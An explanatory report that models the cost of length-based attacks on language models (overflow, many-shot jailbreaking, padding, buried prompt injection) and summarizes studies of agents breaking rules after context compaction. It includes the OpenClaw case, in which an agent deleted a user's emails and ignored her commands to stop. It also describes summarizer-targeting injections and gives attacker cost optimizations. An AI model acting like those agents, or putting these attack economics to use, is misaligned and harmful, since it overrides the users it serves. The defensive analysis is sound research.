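# How longer context windows change the cost of attacking language models

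## Context windows, token prices and how the cost of an attack is counted

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. It processes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and companies that sell access to these models charge by the token. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens in the common models of early 2023 to about a million in the leading models of late 2026, which has made some attacks cheaper and others more expensive.

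The context window holds several kinds of text. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the model receives the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the service), the conversation so far, any attached documents and the question. A model working as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, also receives the result of each tool it uses. The model's answer has to fit in the window too. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which input can fill at most 922,000 and output at most 128,000.

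All of this reaches the model as one run of tokens. Markers separate the parts, but the model's training determines whether an instruction from the operator outweighs a sentence in an attached file. OpenAI warns in *Using GPT-6*, its guide for developers, that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in the files it opens, and strongly recommends auditing those files.

Context windows grew in a few large steps. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Anthropic offered 100,000 tokens with its Claude models that May, and Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a million in February 2024. Windows of that size are now common among leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* advertises up to a million tokens on the service through which developers use Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model for technical work,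 and its *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same figure for the preceding version. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* also lists a million tokens for that Google model and equates this to about 1,500 A4 pages. At that rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 4,096 tokens would fill about six pages.

### Four attacks that depend on length

In a direct attack, or jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something it was trained to refuse. Other attacks come from a third party who never talks to the model. Four attacks, some of each kind, depend on how much text the model takes in.

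An overflow attack supplies so much text that earlier instructions drop out of the context window or no room remains for an answer. Many agents now avoid the limit through compaction, which shortens their history, usually by summarizing it. An attacker can therefore also exploit whatever the summary leaves out.

Many-shot prompting is a direct attack that fills the prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour, each called a shot. Its success rises as a power law in the number of shots, and a larger context window fits more shots.

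Harmless padding adds long, innocuous text to a harmful request to weaken the model's refusal. Unlike many-shot prompting, it needs no examples of bad behaviour.

A buried injection, also called indirect prompt injection, is an instruction that a third party hides in a document, web page or tool result. The model reads it while working for an honest user, who may never see the instruction.

### The cost of one success

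Few attacks work every time, so the cost per success is a more useful measure of an attack's cost than the price of one prompt. It equals the attacker's average spending per try divided by the attack success rate.

Let *F* be the fixed cost of finding the attack, in labour and in test runs, and *n* the number of times the attacker then uses it. Each use sends a prompt of *L* tokens at a price of *p* per token, and a share *s* of the uses succeed. Over all *n* tries the attacker spends *F* once and *pL* each time, and gets *sn* successes. Total spending divided by total successes is

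cost per success = (*F*/*n* + *pL*) / *s*

Invented figures show how these costs trade off against the success rate. Suppose that finding the attack takes $1,000 of work, that the attacker uses it 10,000 times, and that the model costs $8 per million input tokens. The search then adds 10 cents to each try. A 2,000-token prompt costs another 1.6 cents to send, so if it works once in a thousand tries, each success costs $116. A 500,000-token prompt costs $4 to send, but if the extra length raises the success rate to 5%, each success costs only $82. If the short prompt already worked 5% of the time, each success would cost $2.32, and the long prompt would be more expensive even if it never failed, at $4.10 per success.

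More generally, when the search cost is small, making a prompt ten times longer lowers the cost per success only if it makes success more than ten times as likely. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so the better a short attack works, the less a longer one can improve on it. When the search cost is high, a smaller improvement is enough, because tokens are then a minor part of the total cost.

Dividing by the attack success rate *s* is safe when *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. Researchers sometimes instead report the share of harmful requests on which the attack works. Dividing by that share can mislead, because a model that refuses a request once may refuse it on every later try, and the attacker would then pay for repeated attempts that all fail.

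### Who pays for the tokens

Many-shot prompting and harmless padding are direct attacks, and the attacker normally pays for every token in them. Longer windows let the attacker send more tokens, and the price rises at least in proportion to the number sent.

In a buried injection, the victim pays for the tokens. The attacker writes the text, perhaps tests it on their own account, and places it where an agent will find it. From then on, *pL* is zero for the attacker, and *n* is the number of times an agent reads the text. The model's prices therefore hardly affect the attacker's calculation, which depends mainly on how widely the text spreads and how often an agent obeys it.

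The victim may pay for the same text many times, because an agent sends its history back to the model at every step. Google Cloud states that its service for live voice and video sessions processes and bills the tokens of past turns again in each new turn, up to the limit of the window. A poisoned document of 10,000 tokens that enters a 50-step session at the start would add about 20 cents to the bill on Claude Fable 5.2 with caching. This charge is minor compared with the harm of a successful attack, such as the agent forwarding the user's mailbox to a stranger.

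Either the attacker or the target may pay for an attack that overflows the context window. A user who floods a model with text pays for that text, but if someone else's agent opens a huge file, whoever runs the agent pays. Google Cloud charges only for requests that return a normal response code, so a prompt that the service rejects with an error is free. A refusal in words is an ordinary response and costs the usual amount.

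Direct attackers generally pay for their tokens, but many people reach a model through a product that another company has built on it, such as a shop's customer service assistant. The company running the assistant pays for the tokens, so a visitor who pastes in a long attack spends nothing. Limiting message length can therefore protect that company's budget as well as its model.

### Token prices in late 2026

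Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version cost $10 and $50. Fable 5.2's input price is the same at any prompt length. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but doubles that for prompts above 272,000 tokens. The higher rate applies to the full request, so a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46.

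Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry that draws on OpenAI's model pages and changelog, it costs $8 per million input tokens, and the price still doubles above 272,000 tokens. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, lists the same base price. Google Cloud has charged $4 per million input tokens for Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon since 1 December 2026, when a half-price promotion ended.

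Google's pricing for long prompts is less clear. The company lists only one rate for each Gemini 4 model, but a general note on the same price list mentions long-context rates for prompts above 200,000 tokens. Google doubles the input price of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro above that length.

Surcharges can be steeper on small models. Anthropic charges 10 cents per million input tokens for Haiku 5.5, its cheapest model, and 50 cents when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. OpenAI raises the price of its cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, from 10 cents to 20 for long prompts. Even with the surcharge, a long prompt to Luna costs a hundredth as much as the same prompt to GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of target can affect an attacker's bill more than the length of the attack does.

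Providers charge much less for text that the model has already processed. The model computes intermediate results for each token in a prompt, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a second prompt opens with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse the stored results and process only what comes after. The customer pays somewhat more than the normal input price to store the opening (the cache write) and a small fraction of the normal price for each later reuse (the cached read). A change near the start of the prompt removes most of the saving, because the model has to process everything after it again.

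Providers introduced the caching discount for honest customers. OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026) describes agents that carry forward the same instructions, tool definitions and earlier turns from one request to the next. An attacker who keeps a long opening fixed and varies only the last lines follows the same pattern and gets the same discount.

### A hundred tries with the same opening

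Suppose an attacker attacks a model 100 times. Every prompt begins with the same 500,000 tokens, which might be padding or a long series of shots, and only a short ending differs. The figures below exclude that ending and the model's output. For the two OpenAI models, the prices per million tokens include the surcharge for long prompts.

| Model | Input | Cache write | Cached read | 100 tries without caching | 100 tries with caching |
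|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $400 | $14.90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $20 | $25 | $2 | $1,000 | $111.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $16 | $20 | $0.80 | $800 | $49.60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | none listed | $0.20 | $200 | $11.90 |

On Fable 5.2, each uncached try costs $4, so a hundred tries cost $400. With caching, the attacker pays $5 to store the opening on the first try and 10 cents for each of the other 99. If one try in a hundred works, caching cuts the cost per success from $400 to about $15, excluding the cost of finding the attack, even though the model is just as resistant as before.

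The totals in the Gemini row are correct only if Google charges the ordinary input price for the first pass and adds no surcharge. If Google doubled its rates for long prompts, as it does for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two totals would be $400 and $23.80. Google might also charge a storage fee. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that fee is $4.50 per million tokens per hour, which would be $2.25 an hour here.

Caching matters more than the headline price. The input price fell by a fifth from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which lowers the uncached total from $1,000 to $800. The cached total fell by more than half because OpenAI also cut the price of a cached read from a tenth of the input price to a twentieth. On Fable 5.2, a cached read costs a fortieth of the input price. These lower prices help a patient attacker as much as they help anyone who runs long agent sessions.

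An attacker who trimmed the opening to just under 272,000 tokens, however, would avoid the surcharge and pay about $30 for the hundred tries on GPT-6 Astra with caching. The 500,000-token version is less than twice as long but costs almost four times as much. Unless the success rate rises steeply between those two lengths, the attacker has a reason to stay below the surcharge threshold.

These totals leave out repeated cache writes and output, and output is the larger omission. The Fable 5.2 price covers five minutes of storage, and OpenAI gives its GPT-6 discount on openings that customers reuse within 30 minutes, so an attacker who pauses between tries may have to pay for the cache write again. At $40 per million output tokens, a hundred answers of 1,000 tokens each would add $4 on Fable 5.2. Current models also reason before they answer, and Google Cloud, for one, bills reasoning at the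 output price. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per try, a hundred tries on Fable 5.2 would cost another $40, well over twice the cost of the cached input. When the long opening costs this little, most of the attacker's money may go on the model's output.

### Why inspection costs honest users too

A provider can put a filter in front of the model to block hostile prompts. This is a system-level defence, meaning one placed around the model, like length limits, permissions and account bans. Hostile prompts can't be identified in advance, so the filter has to scan every prompt, and nearly all of them are innocent.

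If inspecting one prompt costs *c*, a share *h* of prompts are hostile and the filter catches a share *d* of those, then the provider spends *c*/(*hd*) for each attack caught. Suppose the filter is a model priced like Haiku 5.5. Reading a prompt of 500,000 tokens at 50 cents per million costs 25 cents. If one such prompt in 10,000 is hostile and the filter catches half of the hostile ones, the provider spends $5,000 for each attack caught. The attacker in the example above spent $4 per try, or 15 cents with caching. For prompts of 2,000 tokens, at the cheaper short-prompt rate, the provider would spend $4 for each attack caught.

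These are list prices, and a provider that runs its own filter pays less, but the proportions are still useful. A 25-cent inspection is about 6% of the $4 that a customer pays for half a million fresh tokens on Fable 5.2, but two and a half times the price of a 10-cent cached read. The filter could also use caching, which would cut its reading cost to 2.5 cents, but only for openings it has seen recently. Longer windows therefore raise the defender's bill even if no one attacks, because honest customers send longer prompts.

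The filter's mistakes also affect honest users. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2's safeguards flag many biology and cybersecurity queries and send them to less capable models, and people whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards through a verification programme. The company has already revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives. Rerouting makes a successful attack less valuable, since the answer may come from a weaker model than the one the attacker paid for.

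Model-level robustness is resistance in the model itself, and it comes mainly from training. The developer pays for that training once and then does not have to pay for a separate reading of each prompt, even one a million tokens long. The training can also burden honest users if it makes the model refuse requests that it should answer.

### What list prices leave out

An attacker who uses a stolen account pays only to steal or buy it, and the owner is billed for its use. The *p* in the formula is then nearly zero, as it is in a buried injection, so long prompts lose their main drawback until somebody notices the charges.

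Free tiers have the same effect on a smaller scale. Google gives developers free input and output tokens on several Flash models, the faster and cheaper Gemini models, but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* ruled out free access to that model through the company's API. In these examples, free access therefore lowers the cost of attacking small models more than the cost of attacking the strongest ones.

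Subscribers pay a flat fee instead of a price per token. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. Within the usage limits, another try costs the attacker nothing extra, but it uses up some of the allowance and, if the provider is watching, risks a ban. Replacing a banned account can cost more than the tokens did, because the attacker may also need a new identity and payment card.

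Rate limits slow attacks down, especially those that use long prompts. On the lowest paid tier for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allows a million tokens per minute. At that rate, the hundred tries with a 500,000-token opening would take 50 minutes if cached tokens count fully towards the limit. In the same time, the attacker could send 25,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens. The highest tier allows 40 million tokens per minute, which cuts the long attack to just over a minute. OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers automatically as they send more requests and spend more. Attackers who can wait can also save money, because Anthropic and OpenAI both halve their prices for batch jobs, which return answers later.

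Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, have no token price for someone who runs them at home. The attacker pays for hardware and electricity, and a long prompt takes memory and time. The attacker has no account that a provider could ban, and the only filters are ones the attacker installs. The attacker can also practice on such a model. If an attack that works on it works on a commercial model too, the attacker has done most of the searching in private and *F* shrinks, while the commercial model's token prices stay the same.

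*F* is the hardest term to get from published sources because it consists largely of skilled people's time and varies with how well the developer has defended the model. Some researchers have therefore measured the price of breaking particular models directly.

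## Experiments on overflow: from the model's window to the agent's memory

When the first overflow attacks appeared, anyone could fill a model's context window for a few cents. Some attacks pushed the operator's instructions out of the window, while others left the model too little room to finish its answer. Larger windows have made both attacks more expensive, and Anthropic and OpenAI now reject overlong input by default. However, agents often summarize their history before the window is full, and a rule omitted from the summary no longer constrains them.

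### Overflow in a small window

Software can keep an overlong conversation going by deleting the oldest text as new text arrives. *Context window overflow*, published by Amazon Web Services in 2024, describes how an attacker could exploit this, using a window of 20 tokens as an example. The window begins with the operator's instructions to be helpful and answer questions. A user then enters a long message with different instructions. Each token beyond the twentieth displaces the oldest one, until only the user's instructions remain.

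In another AWS example, a request placed after a long stretch of filler text produced a table of people's names. AWS presents this as the retrieval of sensitive information, but the names include John Doe and Jane Smith, so the model may have made them up.

Overflow can also cut an answer short, because input and output share the window. In the HackAPrompt competition of 2023, more than 2,800 people tried to make language models abandon their assigned task and output an exact phrase. ChatGPT often added more text after the phrase, which disqualified the attempt. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that one team solved this by adding thousands of tokens to its input, leaving room for only five in the answer. The team already had a prompt that produced the phrase, and the extra text only cut off what followed.

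The organizers deducted points for long prompts but doubled the score for beating ChatGPT, so a 4,000-token prompt that beat ChatGPT earned more than a short prompt that beat another model on the same challenge.

### What happens to overlong input now

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, the company's API returns an error if the input alone exceeds the window. OpenAI's API does the same by default, but developers can choose a setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation instead. One user reported in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that this setting started cutting at about 75,000 tokens, far below the limits of the models they tried. Anthropic's guide adds that chat interfaces, including its own, can also drop the oldest text first. So eviction still happens, but it depends on the software around the model.

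Using up the room for output has also become harder. GPT-6 Astra's input and output limits add up to its full window, so even the longest permitted input leaves the whole output allowance free. Recent Claude models do accept input that leaves too little room for the output, and they stop generating when the window is full. The API then reports why the answer ended, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to treat the answer as truncated.

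### What it costs to fill a window

At $8 per million tokens, filling a 4,000-token window costs about 3 cents and filling a million-token window costs $8. But prices have changed along with window sizes, so the table uses the input price from when each model was current.

| Model | Date | Largest input, in tokens | Price per million | Cost to fill |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 4,096 | $2 | $0.008 |
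| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8,192 | $30 | $0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $8.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | 922,000 | $20 | $18.44 |

GPT-4 is a fairer comparison than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap model, because it was OpenAI's strongest model in early 2023. Fable 5.2's window is about 122 times as large as GPT-4's but costs only 33 times as much to fill, because the price per token is almost three quarters lower. Filling it costs almost a thousand times as much as filling GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

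Anthropic has also dropped a surcharge on its million-token models. In 2025, its *Understanding the context window* listed double the normal input price for requests above 200,000 tokens.

An $8 prompt is an obstacle to someone who wants to attack thousands of chatbots, but not to someone after one valuable target. That is the price of filling the model's window, and many applications have much lower limits.

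### Limits below the model's window

AWS points out that an application's window is often smaller than the model's, for example because the developer or the service limits it. If an application drops the oldest text after 8,000 tokens, an attacker can push out its instructions for about 6 cents at Fable 5.2's price, even if the model can read a million tokens. A safety filter can also have a shorter window than the model it guards, in which case the model can read text that the filter misses.

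*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how common coding agents compact their context. When the history passes a threshold below the model's limit, OpenAI's Codex has the model summarize it and continues from the summary. Google's Gemini CLI works similarly, while Anthropic's Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as shortening large tool results.

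The agent could write a fresh summary from the full history for every query, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 at Claude Fable 5's prices and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore build each new summary on the last one, and usually have no way to recover an instruction once a summary has left it out.

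Estimates of when compaction starts differ widely. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) says practitioners report triggering it at as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, citing *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Kang and colleagues tested ACON, a compression method, on research benchmarks, so those numbers may not describe commercial agents. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90–95% of the window. Developers can also set their own threshold (OpenAI, *Create a model response*).

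At $8 per million tokens, 5,000 tokens cost 4 cents and 900,000 cost $7.20. But an attacker who gets someone else's agent to read a long document can make compaction happen sooner without paying for the document's tokens.

### Rules that disappear in the summary

Compaction can cause harm without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent started deleting emails anyway and ignored her commands to stop. Yue said that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

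Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran a similar task 100 times with an open-weight model. The agent never deleted an email before compaction at 100,000 tokens. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the user's instruction.

Chen's experiment, published in June 2026, covers more models and more kinds of rule. Each session opens with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does a series of harmless tasks, then receives a request it can't carry out without breaking the rule. Chen ran each of nine tasks three times for every combination of seven models and seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, and no action had any real effect.

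While the full history was in the window, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, the violation rate rose to 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, so compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

Chen also argues that compaction can be worse than never stating a rule, because DeepSeek's violation rate was 59% after compaction and 37% with no rule. But each condition had 27 sessions, so the difference is between 16 violations and 10, which could easily be chance.

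The evidence that the missing rule caused the violations is much better. For five of the models, Chen had another model judge whether each summary, including those from sessions with an attacker, still contained the rule. The agent broke the rule in 38% of the 315 sessions where the summary omitted it and in none of the 90 where the summary kept it. Chen then edited summaries for GLM-5.1 directly. The model took the forbidden action 60% of the time without the rule and never took it once the rule was restored.

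The 30% figure depends on the settings. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that preserved the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

### Whether a larger window protects the rules

A larger window lets an agent compact its context less often. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold on long research and programming tasks. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, OpenAI's models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000, those models and Claude Opus 4.6 compacted 0.7 to 2 times. One set of programming tasks included three rules against cheating. The average summary omitted about one of these rules after the first compaction and about two by the tenth.

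But each compaction of a longer history can lose more. Wang and colleagues inserted users' instructions into histories of different lengths. In one set of agent sessions, about 90% of the instructions survived compaction at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the history grew. Across all their main tests, most of them at 100,000 tokens, only 17% survived. They measured single compactions, so it's unclear whether a few large ones preserve more over a whole session than many small ones.

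A lost rule does not always change what the agent does, or explain why it misbehaves. Salle and colleagues found that their agents had started cheating before the first compaction. They suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat that rule.

### Company rules and trained-in norms

In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points. These were rules that a model could not guess, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. For safety norms that models learn in training, the increase was only 6 points. Compaction never led a model to disclose a customer's social security number or switch off audit logs, although it raised the rate of production data deletion by 14 points.

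This is an advantage of model-level robustness, since compaction cannot remove what a model has learned in training. However, a developer can't train a general model on every customer's spending limits and email policies, so those have to go in the context window.

Real coding sessions show a similar weakness. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions that users had given in 44 sessions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions on which features to build, but roughly 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its own files what it was building, but a request not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

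### Why the summarizer matters

Chen also had three models continue from one another's summaries. The table shows how often each combination broke a company rule in 15 sessions.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed almost unaffected by compaction, but it broke the rule in more than half of its sessions when given DeepSeek's summaries. Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, drives the failure. The summarizer's role is well supported, since average violation rates range from 9% to 60% depending on which model wrote the summary. But they also range from 29% to 55% depending on which model acted on the summary, so the agent matters too.

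General ability is a poor guide to how well a model preserves rules, since Claude's summaries led to far more violations than GLM's. The Claude model was Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind Anthropic's current best, and newer models may do better. Models also differed widely in Salle and colleagues' tests, where GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules from each summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

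Deleting old messages can be even worse than summarizing them. Chen tested a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the most recent messages, much like the window in AWS's illustration. The agent broke the rule in all 20 sessions. With a method that kept the beginning and end of the history, the agent never broke the rule, because the rule was at the beginning.

These results conflict with *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review that suggests instructions are lost because the context is rewritten, not because it is shortened. The review cites an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarizing. But as Salle and colleagues note, both methods left the original task prompt in place. Shortening is safe only if it doesn't remove the instructions.

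### When an attacker targets the summary

Chen tested two ways an attacker could try to make the summary omit a rule, assuming the attacker controls only text that the agent reads, such as a document or a tool result. One method added a large amount of harmless text to crowd out the rule, and the other planted an instruction for the summarizer.

Neither attack raised the overall violation rate, which was 26% with the extra text and 28% with the planted instruction, compared with 30% after ordinary compaction. But the attacks worked on some models that ordinary compaction had hardly affected. The planted instruction raised GLM's rate from 0% to 22%, and the extra text raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 4% to 19%. Claude's rate fell from 19% to 0% under both attacks.

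Chen then tried several wordings of the instruction on three models and picked the most effective one for each. With company rules only, violations reached 100% for DeepSeek, 85% for GLM and 65% for Claude. A long hostile document with no instruction to the summarizer had already produced rates of 85%, 40% and 40%, so the best wording added 15 to 45 percentage points.

This attack needs little searching, because Chen compared only six strategies. Wordings chosen for DeepSeek or GLM usually worked on the other as well, but succeeded against Claude only 10–20% of the time. But another of the six strategies produced violation rates of 95% for DeepSeek, 60% for GLM and 65% for Claude, so an attacker who doesn't know which of these models writes the summaries can use it against all three.

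### Putting the rule back

The simplest remedy is to keep the rules outside the summary. In a method Chen calls constraint pinning, the agent's software stores each rule separately and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% on all seven models, after ordinary compaction and under the two original attacks. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full history.

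The inserted text averaged about 47 tokens. At $8 per million tokens, that adds about 38 cents per thousand calls without caching. Having a second model inspect the full history would cost far more.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar remedy, in which a small model collects the user's instructions as they arrive and the software attaches them to the summary. This preserved over 90% of instructions, and agents then made the compliant choice in 93–96% of test questions. A reminder was less reliable in the researchers' email experiment, where repeating the user's instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 in 100 to 13 in 100.

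Rules in the system prompt did not need this protection in Chen's tests because the software preserved system messages during compaction. Violations did not increase when the rules were in a system message, but rose by 50 points when the same rules came from a user, 45 when they were in the agent's memory and 33 when they arrived in a tool result. Operators can therefore protect their standing rules by putting them in the system prompt, if their software preserves it. Users like Yue, who give their instructions in conversation, usually can't do this.

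Pinning can also fail when an attacker pretends to be the operator. A fake policy update in the recent, not yet summarized part of the conversation raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that the conversation could not override reduced violations only to 10%. The model receives the real rule and the fake update in the same sequence of tokens and does not reliably distinguish which one has authority. Chen proposes giving operators a separate channel that text in the conversation cannot imitate.

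Restoring a missing rule also doesn't remove a permission that the summarizer invented. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found false permissions in 0.1% of one small open-weight model's summaries and 1.3% of another's, with no attacker involved. Replacing those sentences with neutral text cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a separate test, Chu planted a false approval in the summary and added the correct permissions after it, but they only partly overrode the approval.

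## Experiments on prompts filled with many examples

Many-shot prompting uses examples to outweigh the instructions in the context window, rather than removing them as an overflow attack does. The attacker writes a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the question they want answered. In 2024, this worked on every model in the first large study of the attack. Models have since become much more resistant, and the attack on its own probably no longer works on the best-defended models of 2026.

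### How examples can outweigh training

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually reply in French without being told to translate. In-context learning does not change the model's parameters, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the context window.

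Refusal training counters this by adjusting the parameters so that a refusal is the most likely continuation of a harmful question. That remains true after a few examples of compliance. But each further example is more evidence that the assistant in this conversation answers such questions, and after enough of them the pattern in the prompt outweighs the training.

*Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) reproduces this conflict in a toy model. The researchers fine-tuned a small network to keep its numerical predictions below a threshold, then gave it examples that exceeded the threshold. With more examples, its own predictions exceeded the threshold more often.

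In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on harmful questions preceded by different numbers of examples. After one example, the activations resembled those for other harmful questions. After 16, they resembled those for harmless questions, and the activations for intermediate numbers of examples fell in order between the two. Chen and colleagues compare this to temporary fine-tuning, in which each example in the prompt has roughly the effect of one training step on that example. The mathematics behind this comparison is approximate.

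### From a handful of shots to hundreds

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They used a model without safety training to write the harmful answers, then shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and sent them as a single prompt. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 answered four kinds of harmful requests. The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per shot. The last column gives the cost of the prompts at Claude Fable 5.2's rate of $8 per million tokens.

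| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods | Input cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% | $0.02 |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% | $0.09 |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% | $0.17 |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% | $0.35 |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% | $0.56 |

A window of 4,096 tokens would hold about a dozen shots of this length, too few for the attack to work often. More shots fit if they are shorter. On yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic attitudes, all five models, including Llama 2 with its 4,096-token window, gave the unwanted answer almost every time once the prompt contained enough shots.

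Part of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack worked on 31% of the requests. HarmBench's creators had tried other automated attacks on Claude 2.0, and the best of those worked on 2%.

A shorter prompt can cost less per success than the longest one. For deceptive requests, the input cost per success is about 48 cents at 32 or 64 shots and 77 cents at 205. For violent or hateful requests, it is lowest at 128 shots, at about $1.21. These costs are based on the share of requests that succeed, so on a particular question, 32 shots may fail every time while 205 succeed.

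The attacker also doesn't need examples of the exact content they want. When Anil and colleagues showed only discriminatory examples and then asked for deceptive content, the attack failed. When they drew the examples from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with deceptive examples. An attacker can therefore write one varied set of examples and reuse it for many questions, which spreads out the preparation work and makes most of each prompt eligible for cached reads.

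### The power law

To predict how many shots an attack needs, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers. This shows progress even when the model still refuses nearly every time. They fitted the results with

−E[log *P*] = *Cn*<sup>−*a*</sup> + *K*

Here *P* is the probability of the harmful answer after *n* shots, and E is the average over many questions. The left side measures resistance, which falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. *C* sets how much resistance the shots can remove, the exponent *a* sets how fast they remove it, and *K* is a floor that resistance approaches but never goes below. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where *C* determines the line's height, or intercept, and *a* determines its slope.

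In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack relies on the same mechanism. If so, a developer who suppresses the attack may also weaken the model's ability to learn from honest users' examples.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn the pattern faster, with higher exponents and fewer shots needed. This may not hold for every task. For an older family of models, results on two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, were accurately fit by a formula in which model size does not affect the exponent.

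### What training does to the attacker's costs

Anil and colleagues measured how the law changed under two kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for them. Ordinary safety training of either kind raised the intercept but did not lower the exponent. The team then trained specifically against the attack, demonstrating or rewarding harmless replies to prompts with up to ten shots. In tests with up to 30 shots, the intercept rose again, but the exponent was largely unchanged and *K* did not change significantly. In its post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic concluded that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

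The formula shows how long the delay is. Suppose *K* is zero and the attack becomes useful once resistance falls to some level *T*. Setting *Cn*<sup>−*a*</sup> equal to *T* and solving for the number of shots gives

*n* = (*C*/*T*)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

Doubling *C* therefore multiplies the shots needed by 2<sup>1/*a*</sup>, which is four if *a* is 0.5. In that case, an attacker who needed 200 shots now needs 800, and at 340 tokens per shot the prompt grows from 68,000 tokens to 272,000. On Fable 5.2, the price of the prompt rises from 54 cents to $2.18.

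Context windows have grown about 250-fold. If the exponent *a* is 0.5, a developer would have to double *C* four times to keep up with that growth. The table shows that this result depends heavily on *a*.

| Exponent *a* | Increase in shots needed when *C* doubles | Increase in *C* that offsets a 250-fold larger window |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 4 times |
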